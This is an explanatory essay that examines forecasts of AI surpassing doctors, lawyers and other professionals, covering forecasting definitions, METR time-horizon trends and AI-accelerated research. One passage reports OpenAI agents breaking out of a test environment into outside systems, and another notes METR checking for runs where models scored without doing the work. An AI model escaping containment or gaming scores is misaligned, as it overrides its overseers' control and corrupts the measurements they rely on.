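# Forecasts that AI will surpass human professionals, and the idea of humans as a biological backstop

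## The claim, and what surpassing a professional can mean

On 18 November 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicted on his social network X that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon outdo doctors and lawyers, and eventually everyone at nearly everything. He added that people could serve as "a biological backstop for intelligence", which most naturally means a reserve to fall back on if machine intelligence fails. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers and volunteers on forecasting websites have published similar predictions, with dates ranging from the next few years into the next century. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, but a good deal of the variation arises because they often use "surpass" to mean different things.

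Musk's post was a reply. The New York Times had just run an article about a small study in which the chatbot ChatGPT scored higher than doctors at diagnosing illness from written case histories; KFF Health News' *Small Study Finds ChatGPT Outperforms Docs At Diagnosing* dates the article to 17 November. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the software company Abacus.AI, posted a screenshot of it, as Indra Group's *These are the two careers you shouldn't study anymore* recounts. She argued that an AI doctor with access to all of a patient's lab reports would diagnose and advise better than most human doctors, and that the same would hold for lawyers and other professions that rest on knowledge. Musk agreed and went further. Benzinga, a financial news service, reproduced his words in full, and they contain four separate claims:

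1. AI "will soon beat doctors and lawyers by a large margin".
2. Eventually it will beat "all humans at almost everything".
3. People can be a backstop for intelligence, because "we are less brittle than silicon".
4. People may also be useful "as a source of will".

The claim about doctors and lawyers can't be tested as it stands, because "soon" has no date and "a large margin" has no scale. In the claim about all humans, "almost" leaves room for exceptions. Musk qualified his point about the source of will with "perhaps" but didn't qualify his point about brittleness, although the comparison between people and silicon is just as open to question.

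The post also contains a tension. If machines become better than people at nearly all work, a human reserve is useful only if it keeps functioning when the machines fail, as a hand pump does when a house loses running water. The backstop idea therefore depends on how machines and people fail, and comparisons of their normal performance are not very relevant to it. Musk had already called biological intelligence a backstop and a buffer at a conference in May 2024, according to a report on Nordot.

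### Some basic terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Older diagnostic programs followed rules that programmers wrote after talking to doctors. *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times article, explains that a language model's skill at diagnosis comes instead from its skill at predicting language.

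An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It picks an action, such as searching a folder, running code or sending a message, receives the result, and picks the next action, until it marks the task as finished. A chatbot can tell a lawyer what a contract should contain, but an agent can also open the client's files, draft the contract, compare it with last year's version and email it. Most professional work is also a sequence of actions in which later ones build on earlier ones.

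A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score systems, and sometimes people, in the same way. The scores can be compared, but they measure performance only on those tasks.

The last term, "median forecast", can mean two different numbers. One is the middle answer in a group of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of this kind for a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). The other is the year in which a single forecast reaches a probability of 50%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each participant's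 three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50% as the group's forecast. With either number, the event is, on the forecasters' own account, about as likely to come after the stated year as before it. Newspapers often print such a year as though it were the expected arrival date.

### Better at what, and than whom

An exam is the easiest place for AI to surpass a professional, because somebody has already chosen the questions, supplied every relevant fact and settled what counts as a good answer. The study in the Times was close to an exam, since it used written case histories. With a real patient, a doctor has to draw out the story, notice what the patient has left unsaid and decide which tests are worth ordering before the problem looks like the one in the study.

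Besides exams, AI can be compared with professionals on tasks, jobs and occupations. A task is a single piece of work, such as reading one scan or drafting one clause. A job is the set of tasks one person is responsible for, and an occupation is all the jobs of one kind. Reddy and Musk drew conclusions about the future of two occupations directly from scores on written cases. They may turn out to be right, but the inference needs an argument, because someone who holds a job also chooses which tasks to do, combines the results and answers for the whole.

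The choice of human matters as much as the choice of work. A system can beat the average practitioner, the best one, or whoever is available at the time. Reddy's comparison was with "most" doctors. Musk wrote "doctors" in November 2024, and in a later post, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Take All Our Jobs Including His* covers, he claimed that AI "is already better than most doctors". This is a weaker claim than his earlier one. In a country with a million doctors, it could be true even if 400,000 of them were better than the system. The relevant doctor also depends on the patient. For someone in a remote village, it may be the only one within reach, or there may be none, while for someone with a rare disease it is the specialist at the end of a chain of referrals.

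It also matters whether the machine works alone, because "AI beats doctors" and "AI makes doctors better" are separate claims, and the same study can provide evidence for the first and against the second. In the diagnosis study, ChatGPT alone averaged 90%, doctors who could consult it 76%, and doctors without it 74%. The Times led with the chatbot's win over the doctors, while UVA Health's *Does Chat GPT Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024), from one researcher's institution, led with the finding that access to the chatbot did not significantly improve the doctors' accuracy.

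A system can also surpass professionals on one of quality, cost and reliability without surpassing them on the others. It may give better answers than a doctor on average and still be a worse choice if its rare mistakes are much more serious than the doctor's. It may match a lawyer's work at a hundredth of the price, which would change the profession even if the work were no better. An average score doesn't show how serious the mistakes are or how much the work costs.

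Finally, a machine may be able to do the work without anyone using it. One example is INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program that computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh began in the 1970s. They gave cases to Jack Myers, a famous diagnostician who headed the medical school's department of internal medicine, and turned his spoken reasoning into code that came to cover more than 500 diseases and about 3,500 symptoms. When researchers tried the program on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it did very well. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who helped to design the ChatGPT study, told the Times that it "was probably better than a human could do". That is one doctor's judgement long after the event, not a controlled comparison. The program was never widely adopted. Entering a case took more than an hour, and its creators wrote that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.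 According to The Star, about half a dozen diagnostic programs existed by the mid-1990s, and none had come into widespread use. If Rodman is right, a computer had surpassed physicians at hard published cases decades before ChatGPT, with almost no effect on medicine.

### The targets forecasters use

Serious forecasters try to fix these choices in advance so that someone can later decide whether the forecast came true, but they have made different choices. The usual umbrella term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary so much that IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* defines the term only by what it "sometimes" means.

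The longest-running survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts has conducted since 2016, does not use the term and defines two other targets. Grace and colleagues told participants that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is very demanding because it covers every task, including physical work. A machine that needs a professional's help does not qualify, nor does one that does the work better but costs more. Grace and colleagues softened the standard by telling participants to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the survey's narrower milestones, feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the machine in less than a year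 if it chose to. If the word is read the same way here, high-level machine intelligence could already exist while every hospital still employs doctors.

The survey's other target is full automation of labour. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and labour is fully automated when this is true of every occupation. The same two instructions apply. As defined, the two targets are nearly the same, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able, or nearly able, to take over every occupation.

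The respondents did not treat them that way. In the 2023 round, the group forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. The next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, still had a gap of 56 years, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists, but they list several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through concrete cases may have made people more cautious. (Healthcare practitioners were the third most common category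 among the write-in answers, which counts against the view that medicine will be automated first.) Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or forecast adoption despite being instructed not to. Whatever the cause, the date for all tasks is a poor guide to when these researchers think a machine could replace a surgeon.

The wording is imprecise even in the specialist literature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses this gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey's definition is stricter because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Combining the survey's date with the review's description therefore produces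 a forecast that nobody in the survey made.

For its question on AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute defines the threshold differently, as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The human standard stays fixed at 2025 performance, so professionals who later improve with the help of AI do not raise it. The forecast is for the year in which more than half of the institute's panellists will agree that such a system exists.

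A system four times as expensive as a lawyer could count as AGI under this definition but would fail the survey's test of "more cheaply". The system wouldn't have to be able to operate on a patient or feel an abdomen. It would also need to meet the standard on only 90% of tasks, so in an occupation with 20 such tasks, the strong professional could still be ahead on two. If one of those two is the decision that carries the legal responsibility, the occupation would still need people. A footnote in the same publication describes the target more loosely, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and the footnote has no cost limit.

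Metaculus, a website on which volunteers forecast future events, takes a different approach and names particular tests. Its easier question began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and now carries the humbler title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It is about a single unified system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

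- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversing with both, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
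- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The harder question concerns the "first general AI system", and its tests need only be within the reach of "at least some humans". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, reproduces the tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to unmask it. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of questions from many fields of expertise, with no field below 75%. It must also solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. In both questions, "unified" means that a single system, rather than a bundle of specialised programs,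 does all of this and can, for example, report on its progress while it assembles the model. Either question can also resolve if a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the criteria.

It is easier to judge whether a system has passed named tests than whether it can do "every task", but the tests are somewhat removed from what people care about. A system could outperform every lawyer and still not satisfy the harder question because it failed the model car test. It could also pass all eight tests without anyone having checked whether it can look after a patient for a week.

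None of the five targets matches Musk's claim about doctors and lawyers. The institute's definition comes closest. Narrowed to those two occupations, it would give a testable forecast that by a stated year, a system on general sale, working without a professional, will outperform a 90th-percentile doctor or lawyer on nine tenths of the profession's non-physical tasks. Musk's wording could mean this, something much weaker, or something much stronger.

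### A job of twenty steps

Tasks and jobs come apart for a reason that simple arithmetic can show. Take a job of 20 steps in which each step depends on those before it, from the first conversation with a client to the signed agreement. Suppose a system gets each step right 95% of the time, that a slip at one step makes a slip at another neither more nor less likely, and that one uncorrected slip spoils the result. The chance that the whole job comes out right is then

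$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

or about 36%. To finish the whole job correctly 95% of the time, the system would need a success rate per step of

$$0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.997,$$

or about 99.7%. On a benchmark of single steps, the move from 95% to 99.7% looks like tidying up the last few points. Counted in errors it is a move from one slip in 20 steps to about one in 390.

Longer chains of steps are less likely to succeed. A system with a 95% success rate per step completes chains of four steps about 81% of the time, chains of 13 steps about half the time, and chains of 50 steps about 8% of the time. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. Because longer tasks fail more often, the horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen, and the same system has a much shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%.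 For the same reason, one user of the Metaculus page on weakly general AI proposed reliable chains of more than 50 steps as a factor to watch, though the suggestion had only one vote.

A human professional could do worse than the system on the first attempt at every step and still complete the job more often. Suppose she gets 90% of steps right at first, but rereads her work and fixes nine out of ten of her mistakes before they do harm. Her effective rate per step is then 99%, and she completes the job about 82% of the time. The system would beat her 95% to 90% on a benchmark that scores first attempts at single steps, but it would complete the job only 36% of the time. Some of the survey respondents who expected full automation of labour to come decades after high-level machine intelligence may have had something like this in mind, although the survey did not test for it.

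The example misleads once the machine can also catch and repair its own mistakes. If it repairs half of them, its success on the whole job rises from 36% to about 60%. If it repairs nine in ten, as she does, its success reaches about 90% and it overtakes her. Agents that write software can already work this way, because a program that fails to run produces an error message that the agent can read before trying again. Multiplying out the raw error rate for such work makes long tasks look hopeless because it leaves out these repairs.

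How much repair helps depends on whether anyone notices the error. A broken program fails visibly within seconds, but a missed diagnosis may not come to light for months, and a badly drafted clause may go unnoticed until the parties end up in court. A checker with the same blind spot as whoever made the mistake will also miss it, and a second copy of the same model has the same blind spots.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that slips are independent. Suppose instead that the system fails at every step of one job in 20, because it cannot handle that kind of case, and makes no mistakes in the other 19. It still gets 95% of steps right, but now it completes 95% of jobs. At the opposite extreme, if every job contained exactly one slip, it would complete none. The same score per step is compatible with any result from 0% to 95% on whole jobs, so the only way to learn how many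 jobs a system can complete is to test it on whole jobs, with the checking and repair that the real work allows.

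## The current predictions and the argument from trends

Musk's 2024 post gave no date for its prediction, but he has since put dates on several versions of the claim. He gave one at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 (NDTV, *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*) and another in a July interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). On 31 August he posted a narrower prediction on X, in reply to Guillermo Rauch, who heads the software company Vercel. The critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces and disputes that prediction in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, where he also quotes a recent remark by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported a further prediction by Musk in September.

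Two more entries in the table below come from other companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a company-wide target. The prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, is worded as in a Fortune headline that ran beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), and Suleyman's own wording may have been more careful.

| Who and when | Claim | Date | Scope | Source |
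|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human" | perhaps by the end of 2026, "no later than next year" | unspecified | NDTV |
| Musk, July 2026 | Nothing left that AI can't do better | in roughly five years | everything "apart from being human perhaps" | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI works "at a superhuman level" | by the end of 2027 | "anything digital" | Marcus |
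| Musk, September 2026 | AI surpasses people | by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | all fields | Jin |
| Suleyman, 2026 | AI automates the work | within 18 months | all white-collar work | headline beside Kahn |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision (a goal) | by March 2028 | research on deep learning and alignment | OpenAI |
| Altman, September 2026 | A "short-term trajectory to superintelligence" now "may happen" | none | superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people in nearly all domains | Marcus |

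Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks AI is heading toward a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz explains this as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates, work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly.

Musk's August prediction is the easiest to test. It excludes physical work, so it doesn't apply to the manual work of surgeons or physiotherapists, but it covers nearly everything a lawyer produces. It is also stricter than his 2024 claim in one respect, because he wrote "anything" instead of "almost everything". If people still do a single digital task better than AI at the end of 2027, the prediction is false. The Free Press Journal lists legal work and accounting among the fields he named, but that list comes from a summary that circulated on X, and he named no profession in the post itself.

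Everyone in the table has money at stake. Musk, Altman and Suleyman run businesses that sell AI, and Anthropic went public in autumn 2026. Marcus complains that Musk's forecasts err "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction", and Quartz reads Amodei's essay partly as a "positioning statement". These financial interests are a good reason to check their arguments, but they don't refute them, since the people who build these systems are also the first to use them. Their interests are also mixed. In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

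Musk explained his reasoning in April 2024, in an earlier version of the prediction that Marcus quotes. The computing hardware devoted to AI was growing tenfold at least every nine months, he said, software breakthroughs came on top of that, and "if you look at that curve it looks insane". Most people who expect AI to surpass professionals soon rely on a longer version of this argument:

1. AI's measured performance is rising fast.
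2. The causes of the rise, namely computing power, better algorithms and money, will continue.
3. Performance on tests carries over to real work.
4. AI that does AI research will speed up the rise.

Someone who accepts the first three premises has reason to think that AI will surpass professionals eventually. The fourth mostly affects how soon.

### Measuring the rise

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how they now measure it:

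1. They assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. They pay skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks they have no reliable timings and use estimates.
3. They connect an AI model to tools and run it six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model collected the points without doing the work.
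4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. They plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fit a trend.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. It can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is $h \cdot 4^{-1/b}$.

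METR first estimated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers imply a gentle slope, with a steepness of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

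A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, rather like those of the imaginary system that failed at every step of one job in 20.

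For the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h = a + d/T,$$

where *d* is the release date in months and *T* is the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put *T* at about seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) allowed that it might have fallen to four months in 2024. METR also tried a straight-line trend and a hyperbolic one, which shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either.

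The paper gave the OpenAI model o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, with a notice that this was the most its existing tasks could reliably measure. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, too few remain to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The same model's 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

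METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The research organisation Epoch AI has a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Naam describes a steady rise in the index over several years and says that, as a rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, but noted that all three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore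 train models by trial and error. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The index and the horizon are not fully independent evidence, because both depend largely on tests whose answers are easy to check.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that the sample of people used to set the human times is "exceedingly small" and biased. Problems with the sample would mostly affect the absolute horizons. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the results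 don't depend on a few odd tasks.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth required less improvement than it appears to on the graph. But outside that range Fithian's relation is close to METR's, and the leading models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so his result casts little doubt on the growth since then.

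### Whether the causes will continue

The growth rate Musk gives for AI hardware can't last long. Tenfold growth every nine months would multiply the world's AI hardware by 10,000 in three years, and neither chip factories nor power grids expand nearly that fast. More efficient chips would close only part of the gap. But the trend argument rests on a much weaker assumption, that the combined progress from hardware, algorithms and spending will continue at roughly its past rate. The others can make up for a shortfall in any one of them.

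METR looked for obstacles of this kind when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. The finding also covers only 12 months, which is a short period for a claim about whole professions.

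One reason to expect slower progress is that some recent gains may be impossible to repeat. Companies have moved a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. Raising that share from tiny to large can produce rapid gains for a few years, but once it can't grow much further, spending on reinforcement learning can rise only as fast as total spending.

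Total spending may be the tighter limit. Altman has said that he is not worried about OpenAI's own plans for building computing capacity but is "worried about the world's compute buildout plans". Marcus reproduces an investor's post that puts OpenAI's purchase commitments at $750 billion through 2030. The companies can sustain this spending only if investors and customers keep paying, and some of the current demand comes from the companies' own staff. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November. Over an eight-hour day, that is $300 an hour. OpenAI pays less than list price to run the models, but an outside firm would have to pay the full price, and at that rate the agents would be no cheaper than many professionals.

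Governments or companies could also decide to slow down. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release after its agents broke out of a test environment and into outside systems. On 7 August it confined its most advanced model, Astra, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that partial restrictions have limited effects. To reduce the total computing power used, a slowdown would have to cover all the large models, and probably all the large companies. Several of these companies support Amodei's proposal, but Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump oppose it.

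### From tests to work

METR warns against reading its graph as a forecast about jobs, because an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what a professional does in an eight-hour day. The people who set the times came to each task without background, like a new employee or a freelancer, whereas an experienced lawyer already knows the client, the file and the judge. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program.

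In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that nobody has data for 95% or 99%, and that unreliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI. He also attributes much of the recent improvement to conventional software tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters and checking programs. If he is right, progress should be fastest where such tools can catch mistakes. At the end of 2024 he proposed ten challenges for AI, some that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could. By his count, AI had solved approximately none of them as of September 2026.

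On reliability, METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates probably grow at similar rates too. High reliability would then arrive later, but on the same trend. This is only an inference, however, and an 80% success rate is still far below what patients and clients expect.

The evidence is mixed on whether the trend extends beyond software. METR's follow-up work covered other domains, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, though the data were weaker than for software. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to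 a senior professional's work than repairing a program is.

The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies, which have recorded how well agents work for their own researchers. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

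Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the same data refute the famous charts. After allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates that combine METR's horizons with Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening.

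Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the system may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Human researchers also fail often, so an 80% success rate may be a higher standard than they meet themselves. Neither point explains why the 80% horizon has grown so slowly.

A rough calculation suggests how OpenAI's doubled success rates and Naam's nearly flat horizon could both be right. It assumes typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for OpenAI's two groups of tasks and fits METR's type of curve to the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The exact values mean little, because each curve is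 fitted to only two points and 13 minutes is far below the task lengths used. Still, it is plausible that agents have started to succeed at many long tasks they used to fail, without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That would fit poorly with Musk's claim about professions, because much professional work depends on getting the ordinary cases right nearly every time.

### AI that speeds up AI research

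If AI helps to build better AI, future progress may be faster than the past trend suggests. AI already does much of the routine work of building AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It says it has built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

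The same report describes how much people still do. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more controlled comparison. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models achieved nothing. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contestants had spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. People were still the better investment for budgets above a threshold of at most $3,300.

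It is harder to establish whether all this has made AI improve faster, and only one outside group has had extensive access to a leading company's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

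The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leaders, which would explain the lower figure. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Their finding may be compatible with METR's, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without any faster growth in training compute. Outsiders can't settle the matter, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by saying that the details would help others go faster (statement reprinted in ETV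 Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls they estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally faster. The second point is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half alone. The overall speed-up is

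$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85.$$

Even if AI did half of the research work instantly, research could go at most twice as fast. OpenAI also expects that as agents take over some tasks, the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. For AI research to go ten times as fast, machines would have to take over at least nine tenths of the present work, including most of the decisions about what to try.

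AI systems may be getting closer to surpassing human professionals. METR's staff heard at Anthropic that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant, but they saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several forecasters brought their dates forward after these reports.

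### From sixteen hours to a month

The dates that follow from the trend depend on where the calculation starts. Take a month-long task to be one that would occupy a person for 160 working hours. From a horizon of 16 hours, that is a tenfold increase, or

$$\log_2(160/16) \approx 3.3$$

doublings. At four months per doubling this takes about 13 months, and at seven months about 23. The table gives the resulting dates, together with those for two stricter starting points: the four hours that Mythos Preview managed at 80%, and the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for real tasks at OpenAI.

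| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, METR's tasks, May 2026 | 3.3 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80%, METR's tasks, May 2026 | 5.3 | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80%, real research tasks, October 2026 | 9.2 | November 2029 | early 2032 |

Musk's deadline for "anything digital" is the end of 2027. Only the most generous combination of assumptions in the table reaches month-long tasks by then, and AI would still fail at half of them. For AI to complete such tasks 80% of the time by the deadline, the horizon would have to double about every month and a half, starting from 16 minutes. Faster AI research could shorten the wait, but it would have to do so dramatically to meet that date. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took a tenth less time than the one before,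 the horizon in the last row would reach a month in late 2028. Naam describes slower growth than any of these assumptions, so the date could also be well after 2032.

The calculation also leaves out most of the differences between taking a test and practicing a profession. It assumes that tasks a hundred times longer differ from short ones only in length, and it starts from software and research, where people tend to find mistakes sooner than they do in contracts. It doesn't account for cost or for the time people would need to trust the results.

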